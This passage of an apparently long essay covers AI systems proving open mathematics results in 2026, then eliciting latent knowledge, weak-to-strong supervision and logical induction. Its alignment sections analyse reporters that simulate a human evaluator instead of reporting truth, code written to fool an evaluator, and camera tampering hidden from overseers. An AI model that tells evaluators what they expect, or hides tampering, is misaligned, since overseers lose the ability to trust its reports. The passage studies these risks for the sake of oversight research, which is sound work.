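The unit distance conjecture was much better known. It concerns the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, each one unit from the next, give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives nearly 2n. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the maximum can't grow much faster than n. More precisely, for any fixed δ > 0, it should stay below n<sup>1+δ</sup> once n is large enough.

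In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs for some fixed δ > 0. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post, reports that the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The extra factor, n<sup>0.014</sup>, is only about 1.2 when n is a million, but it grows without limit as n increases.

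Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the proof uses ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. The proof is 18 pages long. A later version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, takes 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that this is mainly because the Lean version had to derive a deep theorem that the 18-page proof could cite. Lean proofs are always longer than ordinary ones, but the difference gives some idea of how much the model took from the literature.

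OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians before announcing it, and nine of them wrote a 19-page companion paper. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Much less is known about how the model found the proof, because AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind such results.

The third result, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, is the easiest to check. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it scales volume near each point. The conjecture is that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1, and the map from (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it.

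On 19 July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented an explicit counterexample in three dimensions and said he had found it using Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. Anyone can check the map without trusting Alpöge or the model, by using a computer algebra program to calculate the determinant and confirm that the map sends two different points to the same place.

But checking the formula does not show where it came from. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom list this case among several where the amount of human guidance is unclear. They note that the users were probably skilled mathematicians and may have steered the search, and that nobody has published the prompts.

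### Hundreds of results at once

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, this time with Lean proofs, from an early version of its next model, Astra. They included solutions to three more Erdős problems. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each result, but did not say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without success (Willison, 2026). *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI confirming that the company had tried other major problems and failed.

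The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by another unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

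If each group answers one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. If the failures took as long as the successes, the total comes to about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per published group. Both figures are rough, because OpenAI left out results it considered minor and some of the published results are only partial solutions.

Some were also wrong. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but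 thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

For most of the manuscripts, nobody has yet worked out how much is new. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own area. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal check. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. An expert who can't follow a proof will struggle to tell which parts resemble earlier work.

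A Lean proof doesn't settle that question either. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The formal proof may also differ from the published one. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, it took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 to formalise and verify it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two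 different proofs.

Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Even if the allegation is false, ideas could also reach a model from private notes and conversations, which outsiders can't search.

In another case, the main ideas came from earlier work. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically well defined. This is the first half of another million-dollar problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, found Balaban's programme very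 complex but saw no obvious obstacle to it. He believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

On 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted the result after checking that the Lean version, about a million lines long, addresses the right problem. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which was still unpublished. If Witten is right, mathematicians had a workable approach for decades and mainly lacked the labour to carry it out. The proof would then have needed new computation, even though its central techniques were already in the literature.

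### A fixed list of open problems

These announcements can't show how often AI systems succeed. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the cost. One project he cites, First Proof, avoids some of these problems by using research questions that mathematicians have already solved but never posted online. In its second round, four AI systems tried ten such questions, and expert referees passed at least one solution for seven of them. The computation cost tens to hundreds of dollars per question.

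Adamczewski and Bloom instead used problems that nobody had solved. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from his site that were open in August 2026 and whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, a model must write a Lean proof of either the conjecture or its negation. The developers' checker accepts only a proof of exactly the right statement. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

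A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit while translating it into Lean.

The team also gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five conjectures:

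| Problem | What Erdős and others asked | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If all subsets of n whole numbers have different sums, must the largest number be at least some fixed multiple of 2<sup>n</sup>? | No | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network be as close as we like to needing only two colours, yet need infinitely many? | No | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
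| 126 | Do the sums of pairs from n whole numbers always have far more than log n different prime factors? | Yes | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Does a network with enough links contain every tree of a given size? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Can every fraction from 1 up to 2 be the growth rate in a certain problem about networks? | Yes | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The official run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each of its two solutions. More attempts clearly helped with some problems, as expected from the earlier discussion of pass@k. But the team tried 56 of the remaining conjectures two to five times each, for a total of 172 attempts, and Astra solved none of them.

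Astra is unlikely to have memorised these five solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) states that no model tested by 29 October had a published knowledge cutoff later than June 2026, which was before the first known solution to any of the 68 conjectures. The October 2025 episode is a reason for some caution, because an overlooked paper could still exist. This is less likely here because mathematicians have given most of these problems a great deal of attention.

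The repeated solutions are further evidence against recall. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six solutions to problem 74 use three different arguments and that the four solutions to problem 126 also use three. The arguments for problem 126 prove different results, showing that the number of primes grows at least as fast as n<sup>1/8</sup>, n<sup>1/3</sup> and n<sup>1/2</sup>. A model recalling a proof would be more likely to give the same one each time. The two solutions to problem 1 seem essentially the same, but this isn't evidence of recall, because the problem may have only one natural solution.

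This evidence will weaken as solutions are published. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's October release. Models trained on those proofs may have stored them, as with the factors of RSA-250. Epoch AI therefore plans to exclude from each comparison any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends.

### Known methods or new ideas?

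A model can't copy a complete published solution to an unsolved problem, but it can still rely heavily on published work. Tao calls this the "degree of contamination" of a problem with prior literature. Adamczewski and Bloom describe it as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a solution from its training data. Towards the other, it applies or recombines known results and techniques, sometimes in ways that would count as real research if a person did the same.

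The ten solutions of October 2025 were already in the literature, and GPT-5 only had to find them. The other cases are harder to classify. A famous problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and experts may take a long time to notice how small the change is. Human authors often help by describing their false starts and where an idea came from, but Tao observes that AI tools reveal little about how they reached a solution, particularly when a company keeps the model secret.

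Several of these results fit the view that AI systems mostly combine known methods and succeed because their training data is so broad. The unit distance proof used ideas from a distant field, and the Yang–Mills proof extended Balaban's work. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) compared public accounts of AI research on 11 problems with papers by mathematicians on the same problems. The accounts of AI research put more emphasis on solving the problem itself and on connecting ideas from different fields. This is evidence of how people and companies present the work, which may differ from how the models did it. Bloom has also pointed out that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

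But Bloom does not think this describes all of them. He names the unit distance conjecture and two of the Erdős problems that OpenAI's model solved in August, 146 and 183, as famous problems on which mathematicians had written many papers. He and Adamczewski call the solution of these problems a watershed moment. Timothy Gowers, who co-wrote the companion paper on unit distance, called that result "a milestone in AI mathematics". Other mathematicians used related techniques to solve further problems within days, which suggests that they had learned something from it. Tao and Lichtman view problem 1196 similarly, although all the ingredients of its solution were familiar.

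The two views are easier to reconcile if we count the work of choosing what to combine. A library of 476,000 papers contains about 113 billion pairs. Nearly all are useless for any given problem, and a useful pair still leaves the details to work out. Wide reading gives a model the results to combine and may help it guess which ones belong together, but finding the right combination can still take a long search. Swanson's example was unusual in that the reasoning was easy once he had the two sets of papers side by side.

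Wide reading also does little to explain Astra's solution to problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture is that any network of n points with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points.

Astra's proof lists the points in every possible order. For each order, it counts the points that have a link to the first one. A point with d links comes first in (n − 1)! of the orders and contributes d each time. Since every link has two ends, the numbers of links at all the points add up to 2m, and the total count is

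2m(n − 1)!.

The proof then shows by induction that if the network is missing some tree with k points, the count is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. So a network with more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points.

Bloom and Adamczewski describe the proof as surprisingly short and elegant. It relies on counting and induction, which every mathematician knows, and mathematicians had already proved many special cases of the conjecture. But for more than sixty years they had not found the right thing to count. Astra found it in only one of three attempts, after 20 hours of work, so it could not simply give the answer when asked. The successful attempt cost $363, far less than the computation that factored RSA-250. It seems that finding this proof requires computation, but that choosing well where to search greatly reduces the amount.

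## What elicitation can extract

Before Astra had worked on the Erdős–Sós conjecture for 20 hours, a better prompt would probably not have got the proof out of it, and neither would a probe of its activations. This matters for plans to supervise very capable models by elicitation, which rest on three premises:

1. The strong model already represents the answer.
2. A weak supervisor's labels teach the model to report what it represents, instead of copying the supervisor's mistakes.
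3. The questions that overseers care about are ones the model had to settle in order to produce its output.

### Does the model already have the answer?

Elicitation depends on the answer already being in the model. A stored answer meets this condition even when the model can't recall it, and extra thinking or a probe often recovers it.

A model may not represent an inferable answer until someone asks for it. For example, it may have learned who performed *Imagine* and whom he married without having combined the two facts. This makes little practical difference, because the question usually prompts the inference, at least if the model can write out its steps. A model may also have drawn the conclusion during training, like the one that inferred which city "City 50337" was.

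Elicitation can extract only what a model already knows, so it can't extract an answer that needs computation until the computation has run. No prompt or probe can find the factors of the 600-digit number in a model that has never calculated them. Fine-tuning would help only if it taught the model a fast method, which would be amortisation rather than elicitation.

### Weak models as supervisors

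The founding experiment on weak supervision used small models in place of human overseers and large models in place of superhuman ones. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, to make a supervisor that was competent but fallible. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels and called its accuracy the strong ceiling. Their measure of success was

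performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that does no better than its supervisor has recovered none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 datasets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The chess task was to give the best first move in a puzzle, and the reward modelling task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

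| Task | Gap recovered by simple fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Recovers more | Rewarding confidence: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% for some small gaps | Recovers less | Several small steps between models instead of one large step |
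| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Little benefit | Extra training on the conversations: about 10–20 points more |

The confidence method adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. In the chess method, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises the next, and so on. For reward modelling, the student first learned to predict the text of the conversations, without labels showing which replies people preferred. None of these methods worked well on all three tasks, and Burns and colleagues say they can't yet explain the poor results on reward modelling.

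On many of the language tasks, the knowledge was easy to elicit. For the largest models, putting five labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning.

### What the ceiling leaves out

Burns and colleagues describe the strong ceiling as intuitively corresponding to "everything the strong model knows". It measures how often a fine-tuned model is right when it answers directly, without search or a chain of thought. In chess, search makes a large difference, as AlphaZero's ratings with and without it showed. A student could therefore recover the whole performance gap on chess puzzles and still miss moves that the same network would find with search.

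The ceiling can also overestimate what the model knew before fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning on correct solutions to chess puzzles may teach a model some chess as well as draw out what it learned in pretraining.

Suppose researchers repeated the experiment with 600-digit products of two primes. The supervisor would factor none of them, and a large model fine-tuned on correct factors would almost certainly factor none either, unless it discovered a method unknown to mathematicians. The gap between their scores would then be zero, and the share of it that the student recovered would be 0/0. This measure therefore can't show that the factors are missing from the models' answers, even though they exist and anyone could check them.

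In the image experiment from the first section, AlexNet supervised stronger models. That experiment also tested only direct answers, since a network can recognise the object in a picture in one pass.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would copy every mistake in them and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues expect this to happen with unlimited training data. Their students trained only briefly on limited data, but some still showed signs of copying the mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks. Finding that point requires correct labels, which a real overseer would not have.

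Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. A short calculation shows how far this went in the best cases. For yes-or-no questions, let w be the supervisor's accuracy. Let c be the share of its correct labels that the student agrees with, and e the share of its incorrect labels that the student agrees with. A student that rejects an incorrect label must be right, so

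student's accuracy = wc + (1 − w)(1 − e),

agreement with the supervisor = wc + (1 − w)e.

The student is right more often than it agrees with its supervisor exactly when e, the share of the supervisor's mistakes that it repeats, is less than one half. This happened in a handful of settings with the confidence method. It is hard to explain why those students rejected more than half of the mistakes they were trained on unless they already represented something close to the right answer.

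Burns and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the model's activations. With correct labels, the probe scored 72% on average, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on correct labels. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained the probe on correct ones, the probe scored 78%. Fine-tuning on these partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to read from the network, although the probe still needed correct labels to find them.

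### Why pretraining matters

Two theoretical papers from 2026 try to explain these successes, and their assumptions help predict when to expect them. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each input as a list x of d numbers. The correct answer is f(v·x), which depends only on how far x extends in one direction, v. The supervisor uses a direction that is only partly aligned with v, and the student has to find v from the supervisor's answers.

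A student without pretraining starts in a random direction, which is almost at right angles to v when the number of dimensions, d, is large. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 if d is 10,000. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that such a student learns essentially nothing when the number of examples is proportional to d, even if all the labels are correct.

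Pretraining can start the student much closer. Let w be its current direction, r the distance between w and v, and g the gradient of its error on the weak labels. Training moves w in the opposite direction to g. Yao and colleagues prove that, in a region around v,

g · (w − v) ≥ μr² − φr,

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student towards v, and φ limits the bias that the supervisor's mistakes introduce. The right-hand side is positive as long as r is greater than φ/μ. Until then, training on the weak labels moves the student towards the truth on average. Closer in, the supervisor's bias can cancel the pull. This would explain why students improve at first and then stop.

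For three example functions f, the proof guarantees a region of only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around v, although simulations succeeded from as far away as about 50 degrees. The proof also assumes normally distributed data and a function with no simple linear or quadratic trend. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that weak-to-strong generalization can occur without pretraining in other mathematical settings.

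They also tested hundreds of intermediate versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open language models. Early in pretraining, students did not surpass their supervisors. The ability to do so then appeared fairly abruptly, and it correlated with the extent to which the models represented concepts as single directions in their activations.

In the other paper, Awano and Suzuki assume that the student has learned from pretraining which small set of directions contains the right one, but not which one it is. If this set has s dimensions, the student needs a number of examples roughly proportional to s<sup>3/2</sup>, however large d is. With s = 100, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

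But they also assume that the supervisor has found almost exactly the right direction, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student's direction will be more accurate than the supervisor's. The student gains a new skill while keeping its other abilities. This setup seems closer to a specialist teaching a generalist than to a person supervising a model that knows more than she does.

In both papers, the student learns most of what it needs to find the answer during pretraining, before it is trained on the weak labels. The answer is also a fixed function of the input that the network can calculate at once. Neither theorem covers a student that has to search for each answer separately.

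### Two reporters that agree in training

The successes with weak labels came from models that happened to generalise well. Christiano and colleagues wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case. In their vault example, the AI system's predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. They propose adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

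This training could produce at least two kinds of reporter. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A *human simulator*, the kind described in the first section, reports what a person would believe after watching the video. People can't label the cases that would tell the two apart.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a method that would favour the translator and tried to find a counterexample to each proposal. One proposal was to have AI assistants teach people enough to label harder cases, but the predictor might still learn things in training that nobody could discover by ordinary science with the same amount of computation.

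Another proposal was to penalise reporters for using a lot of computation. The translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator must reason through each video as a person would. But imitating human reasoning about the training cases may take fairly little computation, and translation takes more as the predictor grows. They found this proposal more promising than the earlier ones because harder training cases might give the translator a lasting advantage. They didn't find any method without a counterexample.

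### An impossibility result

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states this difficulty as a theorem. The paper describes the world with a causal diagram that shows which facts influence others and what each agent can observe. It calls an answer truthful if it is true, and honest if no other answer is more probable under the agent's own model of the world, given what the agent has observed.

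In one example, an AI system learns to label code as correct or incorrect, and an engineer scores its labels. All her judgements in training are right, but she would miss some subtle bugs in code written to fool her. The system could learn to predict whether the code is correct, or to predict what the engineer would say. Either policy would get a perfect score in training.

Friedl and colleagues prove two main results about an agent that performs optimally by the evaluator's standard:

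- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every such agent simulates the evaluator and is therefore dishonest.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among optimal agents may produce the simulator.

The result about perfect evaluators is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, but doesn't estimate how often training would go wrong. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internals, or that favour honest agents for some other reason, such as simplicity.

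In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, student models avoided many of their supervisors' mistakes. This doesn't contradict the result about fallible evaluators, because the students were not optimal at predicting the weak labels. They had trained too briefly, and large models seem to have trouble imitating the mistakes of small ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not last, because a future model trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes.

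### Reading the predictor or doing science

Another objection is that eliciting latent knowledge reduces to one of two larger problems. If the reporter's output must match what is true of the vault, its trainers need correct labels for cases humans don't yet understand, and getting those labels amounts to automating science. If the output only has to match what the predictor represents as true, the trainers need to know which parts of the predictor's network represent which things. That amounts to automating mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its output.

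Labels can't establish what the parts of the network represent, because many ways of translating between words and the network will fit the same labels. Suppose the network has a million internal features that are each on or off, like coin flips. With 20 yes-or-no training answers, about one feature would match all 20 by chance, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. More answers would soon rule out chance matches, but not a feature that represents what a person would say, because that feature matches every label a person gives.

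Interpretability and automated science may be less separate in practice, since scientific knowledge would help people interpret a network, and interpreting a network would help them gain scientific knowledge. The difference still matters for answers that need new computation. Interpretability can recover only what the network already represents. Automated science could include new calculations and observations, so it could produce answers that no network contains yet, but this would not be elicitation.

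### What the predictor counts as knowing

Whether latent knowledge includes uncomputed consequences depends on what it means for the predictor to "know" something. Christiano and colleagues don't have a formal definition. They give informal criteria for clear cases, without claiming that all knowledge must meet them. Leaving aside those about language, the main criteria are that:

- the question is about a definite fact in the world, which has observable effects;
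- the fact matters to the predictor's task;
- some feature of the predictor's computation is reliably correlated with the fact, and this correlation helps the predictor do well, including in the case at hand.

Camera tampering meets all of these conditions. In the abstract of a talk on the subject, Christiano gives the simpler example of a video model that infers objects' positions and velocities to predict the next frame.

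Elicitation cannot extract the factors of a number that nobody has factored, because nothing in the predictor's computation is correlated with those factors. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor that sees an encrypted message could not feasibly work out the original text, and that both an honest reporter and a human simulator might fail in such a case. But they hope a reporter could translate deductions that the predictor has carried out, like any other part of the predictor's reasoning.

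The predictor's knowledge includes only the consequences it has already inferred. The finished system must also run about as fast as one without a reporter, which leaves little time for a long calculation whenever someone asks a question.

Friedl and colleagues, by contrast, assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world. They mention that an agent with more computing power might infer more, but set this aside. Their assumption brings back logical omniscience. Suppose a screen in the vault displays the 600-digit number, and one of the facts in the agent's model is the smaller of its two prime factors. An agent that made perfect use of the rules of arithmetic would give the true factor a probability of 1, and by the paper's definition no other answer would be honest.

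A real model that gave no factor would fail this standard even though it was concealing nothing. The danger of evaluation simulators doesn't depend on the assumption, because a model with limited computing power can also learn to give the answers its evaluator expects. But the definition of honesty needs to change before it can apply to questions the model hasn't had time to work out.

### Side effects that nobody has worked out

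The remaining premise is that the model has already computed the answers to the questions overseers care about. Camera tampering again fits well, and Christiano and colleagues give a good reason: a disaster rarely looks normal on camera unless someone works to make it look that way. A screen that a thief puts in front of the camera could show anything, and it will show a safe diamond only if someone makes sure that it does. A predictor that gets the picture right should therefore contain traces of the deceptions that overseers most fear.

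Side effects out of the camera's view don't take any such work. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the original report, describes a hypothetical system that predicts what the cameras will see over the next hour. Suppose such a system searches many plans and picks one of 5,000 commands to the vault's locks and motors, because the predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal throughout. The commands also leave the building's control program in a state it has never been in before. That state and the program's rules determine whether the fire exit will unlock itself three weeks later.

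The predictor can predict the next hour of video exactly without computing what the fire exit will do, because nothing in that video depends on the exit. Christiano and colleagues remark, in another context, that further computation serves no purpose once a predictor has predicted the video. The search doesn't need to evaluate the exit either, because it keeps a plan if the video looks good.

An overseer who could read every activation would find no answer about the exit. A direct translator would still be useful to her, because it could report that the predictor contains no answer. A human simulator would probably report that the exit will stay locked, since a person would assume that after watching the video.

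Unlike plans that fool the camera, plans that unlock the exit gain no advantage in the search if the exit doesn't affect their score. But the search doesn't avoid them either, and a long, unusual sequence of commands may have side effects that ordinary use of the vault never had. The same problem arises if the million lines of code from the first section mishandle a rare input that the model never considered.

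### Making the side effect a new question

One reply is that the overseer can ask about the fire exit. The model then simulates three weeks of the control program's operation, which produces an answer to elicit. Christiano and colleagues hope that their methods would also work on algorithms that a model runs in a scratchspace, so the methods might work on this kind of simulation. On this view, uncomputed side effects are no objection to elicitation, because the model can compute them first.

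Simulation can reveal many side effects, and a computer might simulate three weeks of a simple control program's operation in a few seconds. But someone has to decide what to simulate. If a vault has 100 devices, there are 161,700 groups of three that might interact badly, and testing each group for one minute would take 112 days. A strong model could suggest which groups to test first, though its suggestions would be guesses rather than findings.

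The system also needs more computation if most plans fail the test. If only one in 50 of the plans with a good video leaves the exit locked, the system will have to simulate about 50 plans on average to find an acceptable one. Some questions can't be answered with any realistic amount of computation. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever unlock a door, and a side effect could depend on a calculation as hard as factoring the 600-digit number.

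In such cases an overseer might do better to accept only plans that end by returning the control program to a standard state whose later behaviour engineers have already worked out. The fire exit would then stay locked whatever the 5,000 commands were, provided they changed nothing else that affects it. This rule would exclude some safe plans, but nobody would have to extract an answer that doesn't exist yet. When she does rely on a simulation, she still needs to check whether the model ran it correctly.

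## Credences and checks for answers that have not been computed

Before anyone simulates the fire exit's control program, a model can honestly answer that it hasn't worked out what the exit will do. It might also estimate how likely each outcome is. But standard probability theory doesn't allow for this uncertainty when known facts already settle the answer, because it assumes that the reasoner has drawn every conclusion from those facts.

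### Watson and the note

Elga and Rayo illustrate the problem with a story. Professor Moriarty gives John Watson a logic problem that takes experienced logicians hours to solve, and will set off a bomb unless Watson gives the correct answer by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that Moriarty has left the solution on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is clearly rational.

Standard decision theory implies that Watson should answer without looking at the note. The solution is a logical truth, so the theory requires his credence in it to be 1 already. Looking would take a tiny effort and couldn't teach him anything.

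In another example, Watson can pay £5 for a bet that returns £100 if a complicated sentence is true. With S for "it is sunny" and W for "it is windy", the sentence is

((S and not W) or S) and not (W and S) and ((S and W) or W).

If Watson's credence in the sentence is p, the bet is worth 100p − 5 pounds to him, so it looks attractive at any credence above 5%. But the sentence is a contradiction. Its first part is true exactly when S is, its last part is true exactly when W is, and its middle part rules out S and W both being true. Watson can discover this by working through the parts one at a time.

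Elga and Rayo treat thinking as another option for Watson, alongside accepting or declining the bet. Thinking takes time but may save him £5, so it can have the highest expected utility. They acknowledge that this threatens a regress, since deciding how long to think also takes thought. At some point Watson has to choose without weighing the time that choosing takes.

### A digit that nobody has calculated

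The definition of π determines the digit in decimal place 10<sup>100</sup>, but nobody has calculated it. A sensible credence that it is a 7 is 1/10, because the ten digits are about equally common in the places that computers have reached, and there is no known reason to favour any of them here.

Suppose someone buys a ticket for each of 1,000 such distant places of π, and each ticket pays $1 if the digit there is a 7. If she pays 10 cents per ticket, she should roughly break even, since about 100 will win. If she pays 20 cents, she should lose about $100. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are equally common in the long run, so even the 1/10 probability depends on inductive evidence.

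The usual probability axioms rule out this credence because they allow only 1 or 0 for a claim that logic already settles. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this kind of uncertainty with uncertainty about a coin tossed out of sight. A person could in principle work out the digit by thinking alone, but could not work out how the coin landed that way.

Several philosophers have tried to relax the axioms. In 1967 Ian Hacking proposed weaker conditions, which roughly require a person's credences to respect an implication only once she has learned of it. This allows Watson to be unsure, but Garrabrant and colleagues object that such proposals leave open what his credence should be before he has the proof.

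In 1983, Daniel Garber addressed a related puzzle, the problem of old evidence. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. When Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right amount, physicists counted this as strong evidence for his theory, although the observations were old. Garber's account was that physicists had learned that the theory implied the observed orbit, which a logically omniscient reasoner would already have known. If people can be uncertain about such an implication, discovering it can raise their credence in the theory.

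Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal requires credences to be consistent with one another only within a limited set of sentences. It inspired Elga and Rayo's rule that a person must respect the obvious logical connections among the sentences she is attending to. Even this rule can be too demanding. A poker player may correctly put the chance that the next card is an ace at 4/52, a heart at 13/52, and the ace of hearts at 1/52. The chance of an ace or a heart must then be 16/52, but Elga and Rayo would often excuse a player who gave a different answer.

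### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced such separate rules with a single test, based on an imaginary market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner sets the prices each day, and a price of 10 cents represents a credence of 0.1. Meanwhile, a slow mechanical process proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

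A trader is a program that uses the prices to choose what to buy and sell. An efficient trader computes its trades for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader's shares are valued under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far still allow. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit.

Suppose the reasoner always sells "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 20, the trader has never had more than $10 at risk. From then on, each new share brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents, so the trader exploits the market.

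The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can compute prices that meet it. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one and looks for prices at which this combined trader would not trade. Such prices exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change continuously as prices change. Without that requirement, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents would have no stable price, because a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price.

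The criterion requires credences to be consistent with one another, as the digits of π illustrate. Suppose a series of places in π is so distant that the reasoner can't calculate the digit at the nth place in the series by day n. For each place there are ten claims, one for each possible digit from 0 to 9. Exactly one is true, so a bundle of one share in each claim is worth exactly $1.

Suppose that on infinitely many days the ten prices for that day's place add up to $1.05 or more. A trader sells one share of each and collects at least $1.05. It waits until the proved theorems guarantee that the bundle will cost it exactly $1, keeps the extra 5 cents, and starts again. Its risk is limited because it has only one bundle outstanding at a time, but its profits have no limit. If the prices kept adding up to 95 cents or less, it could buy bundles instead. The same argument works for any fixed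 gap, so in a market that meets the criterion, the sum must approach $1.

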